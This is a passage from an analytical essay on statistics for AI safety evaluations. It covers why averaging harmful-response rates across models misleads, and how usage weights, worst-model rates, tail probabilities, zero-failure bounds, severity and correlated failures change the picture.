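Both figures assume that harmful requests are spread across the models in the same way as all other requests, which is doubtful because someone who wants harmful help has a reason to look for the bad model. If half of all harmful requests went to a model with 1% of ordinary use, 2.55% of them would succeed, 17 times the usage-weighted figure. If someone made 20 independent attempts on one model, the bad model would comply at least once 64% of the time, and any one of the others 2% of the time. For this kind of misuse, the relevant estimand is the failure rate of the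 worst model within the person's reach. Testers should measure it on fresh prompts because of the winner's curse.

### How use is spread over models

Weighting models by usage requires usage data, and the 2026 figures conflict. In June, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had lost its majority. In November, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported an estimate that put its share of sessions above 81%.

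The June figure, from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, measures monthly users, while the November figure covers 76 billion visits to the websites and apps of six chatbots in September. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026) gives the shares of monthly users at the end of May as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a month is a monthly user of both but adds far more visits to ChatGPT. If the bad model in the example had the largest assistant's share, the usage-weighted failure rate would be 2.4% with the June figure and 4.1% with the November figure. Visits are probably a better weight than monthly users for harm that accumulates with use, although a count of requests would be better still.

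An assistant's market share also doesn't show how much each model is used, because one assistant can run on several models and change them without notice. The best public data on individual versions come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every major developer. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks 358 versions there from February 2024 to October 2026. In the median week, the ten largest versions accounted for 88% of the revenue from paid models. If a roster of 72 models included those ten, weighting all models equally would give the ten only 14% of the total weight.

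The weights also depend on the unit used to measure usage. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models handled about 48% of OpenRouter's tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge for. These models are usually cheap, so weighting by revenue would give them a much smaller share. Neither unit is ideal for safety, because an agent can use a million tokens on one harmless task while a dangerous answer takes a few hundred.

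Usage weights also go out of date quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading version loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period. If the bad model's share of use fell from 60% to 30% in twelve weeks, the usage-weighted rate would fall from 3.04% to 1.57% without any model becoming safer. Holding the weights fixed removes this effect, just as holding the mix of developers fixed removes the effect of changes in the roster.

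OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Zhang and colleagues note that its data leave out developers' own consumer products and large companies with negotiated contracts, and that the remaining buyers are unusually ready to switch. Their caution is more convincing than the claim in *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, that the data are a representative cross-section of how developers and end users call on models. Although a buyer on OpenRouter can change models by editing one line of text, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that only 35.8% of applications there used two or more models in the latest month, and that the median application sent all its tokens to one. Most ordinary users therefore face the failure rate of a single model, and an average over models describes their risk only as a group. Someone looking for a permissive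 model has more reason to switch than other buyers and can do so just as easily.

### The chance that a new model crosses a threshold

A regulator or a buyer may have a limit in mind, and want to know how likely the next model is to exceed it. If true effects follow a bell curve, the answer is:

P(new model's true effect > c) = 1 − Φ((c − pooled mean)/τ)

Here c is the threshold, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Meta-Analyses* (Mathur and VanderWeele, 2017) uses a version of this formula that allows for bias in medical studies. Setting the bias to zero gives the version above.

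In the earlier example with six models and a sentence about a manager's approval, REML gave a mean of 8.5 points and a τ of 6.3. The estimated chance that the sentence raises a new model's rate of harmful answers by more than 15 points is 1 − Φ(6.5/6.3), or 15%. Mathur and VanderWeele also give a formula for the standard error of this estimate, which is about 13 points here, so the true chance could be close to zero or as high as 40%. With sixty models and the same mean and spread, the standard error would fall to about 4 points.

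A regulator may care more about the next ten models than the next one. If each had an independent 15% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one would cross it is about 80%. The pooled mean can be well below the threshold even when at least one model is likely to cross it.

The estimated probability that a true effect falls below a threshold depends much more on the assumption of a bell curve than the estimated mean does. Sui and Tipton (2026), in *Meta-Analysis Without Normality*, compare three distributions of true effects that all have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so an analyst who knows only the mean and τ cannot tell them apart. The chance of an effect below zero is 16% for a bell curve, 10% for a distribution with a long upper tail, and 27% for a mixture of two groups.

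The formula fails badly for the ten models, whose failure rates have a mean of 0.59% and a standard deviation of 1.55 percentage points. It gives a 40% chance of a rate above 1%, although only one of the ten models exceeds 1%. It gives about a one in 450 chance of a rate above 5%, although one of the ten has already reached 5%. It also implies that 35% of models have failure rates below zero. The log-odds scale removes the negative rates and gives a more sensible 6% chance of exceeding 1%, but the chance of exceeding 5% stays at one in 450.

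Sui and Tipton propose building the distribution from 20 or 30 small bell curves at fixed positions, with a penalty that keeps the result smooth unless the data support a less smooth shape. In their simulations, this method estimated tail probabilities much more accurately when there were many studies with very different effects. It could suit a set of a hundred models, but with ten, a simple count is less misleading. One of the ten models exceeded the threshold, a share with a Wilson interval of 2% to 40%.

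All these calculations assume that the models are exchangeable. This assumption is hardest to defend for the most capable new models, which are often the ones a regulator worries about most.

### No failures in 6,000 responses

Suppose testers give 300 harmful prompts to each of 20 models, and no model ever fails. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would have a 4.9% chance of passing all 300, so the usual 95% upper bound on each model's failure rate is about 1%. If the testers pool all 6,000 responses, the bound falls to 0.05%.

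The lower, pooled bound applies to each model only if all 20 have the same failure rate. If the rates differ, it is still valid for their average, provided that each model receives its own independently chosen prompts, but one model could be much worse. For example, if one model failed 1% of the time and the other 19 never failed, that model's rate would be 20 times the average of 0.05%, and there would still be a 4.9% chance of seeing no failures.

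If all the models answer the same 300 prompts, even the bound on the average is too optimistic. Suppose every model fails on one kind of request, which makes up 1% of harmful requests. A set of 300 prompts will contain none of that kind 4.9% of the time, and then the test will find no failures in any of the 20 models. For claims about untested prompts, the 6,000 responses may be no more informative than 300 would be.

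The winner's curse also affects results with no failures. Among 100 models that each fail 1% of the time, about five will show no failures by luck, so the 1% bound does not hold for a report that covers only those models.

An upper bound on a model's failure rate is less reassuring the more requests the model will handle. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) borrows a measure from software engineering, the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. A model that fails 0.05% of the time has a 61% chance of handling 1,000 harmful requests without a failure. At a 1% failure rate, the chance is about one in 23,000.

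An average failure rate gives the wrong chance that a model will complete many requests without a failure. In the example of the bad model, each of the nine good models has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 requests without a failure, and the tenth has almost no chance. The average chance across the ten models is therefore 33%, but calculating it from their mean failure rate of 0.59% gives 0.3%.

Such counts cannot measure the risk of rare catastrophes. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million requests, testers would need about three million independent prompts without a failure. If they split those prompts evenly across 20 models and saw no failures, they could bound the average failure rate at one in a million, but each model's rate only at one in 50,000. Evidence about catastrophic failures has to come mostly from other sources, such as tests of whether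 a model has the dangerous ability at all and attacks that actively search for failures.

### Severity and the kinds of requests people send

Expected harm is the number of requests multiplied by the failure rate and the average severity of a failure. Most safety tests provide only the failure rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail scores. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

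A pass-or-fail score counts an insult and usable instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Suppose the bad model's failures are all insults with a severity of 1, while one of the nine good models fails by giving dangerous instructions with a severity of 1,000. Per thousand harmful requests, the bad model causes 50 units of harm and the good one causes 1,000. The pass-or-fail score therefore ranks these two models in the wrong order for harm, and averaging over more models cannot correct that. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also distinguish reliability from safety, since a system can fail often without causing serious harm, or fail rarely but catastrophically.

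The mix of requests matters as much as the mix of models. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs a system receives in use its operational profile. Yu and colleagues approximate one with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and multiply each model's failure rate on a kind of request by how common that kind was in the collection. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo failed to refuse 35% of prompts for sexual content and 32% of prompts about violence and extremism. Sexual content was about 7.5 times as common in WildChat, so the estimated failures came to 2.06% and 0.25% of all requests. The models are old and the test prompts differ from what people type, but the calculation shows how much a benchmark's average depends on how many prompts of each kind its designers wrote.

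In a second example, Yu and colleagues extend the calculation to dollars. They consider a platform that receives 3.65 million requests a year and runs a model that reproduces copyrighted text in about 0.6% of jailbreak attempts. About 1% of requests are jailbreaks, roughly one infringement in 500 leads to a lawsuit, and a typical award is $31,591. Without rounding, the product is about $13,000 a year, which they report as "on the order of" $10,000.

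That figure is probably too low as an expected value, because it uses the typical award, which is the centre of the distribution on a logarithmic scale. Expected harm requires the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards can dominate. The published range, two standard deviations either side of the centre, is $345 to $2.9 million. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, their average is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected liability is nearer $170,000 a year. Yu and colleagues chose the typical award to avoid basing the estimate on rare cases. This may be a reasonable simplification for copyright, but for dangers such as biological weapons, rare cases account for most of the expected harm.

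They also suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in use and adding a safety margin. This makes sense to the extent that benchmarks leave out some attacks and situations. But a benchmark made of harmful prompts overstates how often ordinary conversations go wrong, so its failure rate is not a lower bound until multiplied by how common such prompts are in use.

Some safety researchers object to the whole approach because AI accidents may come from interactions between people, organisations and software that no failure rate captures. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk. This is a fair defence of rough estimates, but it doesn't justify using an average failure rate reported to two decimal places as a measure of risk.

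### When the mean is the right quantity

The mean is appropriate when somebody has to make one decision for many models. For example, a company might let its departments choose their own models but want one standing instruction for all of them. The average change across models is a sensible guide for choosing that instruction, and the system prompt that Bonás and colleagues tested on 30 models is a good candidate. The company should still check for models on which the instruction backfires.

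A regulator who sets one rule for all developers is in a similar position, but the weights matter more. Suppose rule A would halve the failure rates of the nine good models and rule B would halve the rate of the bad one. The equal-weight mean falls by 0.045 percentage points under A and 0.25 under B, so B looks more than five times as good. But if the bad model has only 1% of use, A prevents about twice as many failures as B. If it has 60%, B prevents 75 times as many as A. A regulator who wants to reduce total harm needs the usage-weighted change.

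The usage-weighted mean also suits harm that adds up over use, such as bad advice on minor ailments or flattery that makes people a little more stubborn. A thousand such failures do about a thousand times as much harm as one, whichever models they come from. Multiplying the usage-weighted failure rate by the number of requests gives the total number of failures, and multiplying that by the average harm per failure gives the total harm.

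This reasoning fails when one model can do most of the damage. If one frontier model can help a novice make a pathogen and 49 other models cannot, the average over all 50 barely reflects the danger. The average is also easy to dilute. Adding ten models with a failure rate of 0.1% to the earlier example lowers the equal-weight mean from 0.59% to 0.35%, but the bad model is as easy to find as before.

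### Failures that all models share

Even a usage-weighted mean doesn't show whether models fail together. Suppose ten models each have a 1% chance of a serious breakdown in a given year. If the breakdowns are independent, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one model breaks down, and when that happens, it is nearly always only one. If the breakdowns all have the same cause, such as an attack that works on every model, there is a 1% chance that all ten break down at once. In both cases, the average rate is 1% and the expected number of breakdowns is 0.1.

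If harm is proportional to the number of models that fail, expected harm is the same in both cases. Shared failures are worse when ten simultaneous breakdowns do more than ten times the harm of one, perhaps because users have no working model to switch to, or because emergency services can deal with only one incident at a time. If harm grows with the square of the number of models affected, expected harm is about nine times as high when the failures are shared.

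Shared failures also weaken safeguards that use one model to check another. If two models each miss 1% of dangerous requests independently, both will miss 0.01% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, about what Kohli found among judges on a different task, both will miss 0.41%. Testers can measure shared failures directly by counting the prompts on which several models fail, but they need each model's result on every prompt, not only its overall failure rate.

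### The average as a baseline or an overview

The equal-weight mean has modest advantages. It needs no market data and doesn't change when one company wins customers from another. Developers can use it as a baseline for judging a new model, and a regulator can track it from year to year. A regulator who oversees every developer may also have good reason not to let the largest one dominate the statistics.

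The mean is a useful baseline when models have similar failure rates, but it is misleading when a few models are much worse than the rest. In the example, a new model that fails 0.5% of the time is better than average, yet it fails five times as often as nine of the ten existing models. Comparing it with the median, 0.1%, would have made this clear. A new model's place in the full list of results is a better guide than either the mean or the median.

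The mean does worse as an overview. Suppose that a year later the bad model's rate has fallen from 5% to 1%, while the rates of the other nine have risen from 0.1% to 0.5%. The equal-weight mean falls from 0.59% to 0.55%, so a regulator who follows only the mean will see a small improvement. If the bad model has 1% of use, the share of harmful requests that succeed has more than tripled, from 0.15% to 0.5%. If it has 60% of use, that share has fallen by nearly three quarters, from 3.04% to 0.8%. The regulator will also miss a fivefold rise in the lowest available rate and a fivefold fall in the highest, which call for quite different responses.

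A regulator can keep the mean as one line of the overview if it appears beside the usage-weighted rate, the worst model's rate and the number of models above a stated limit. Publishing every model's rate, with its uncertainty, would be even more useful, because a hospital, an insurer and a biosecurity agency could each apply weights that fit their own risks.
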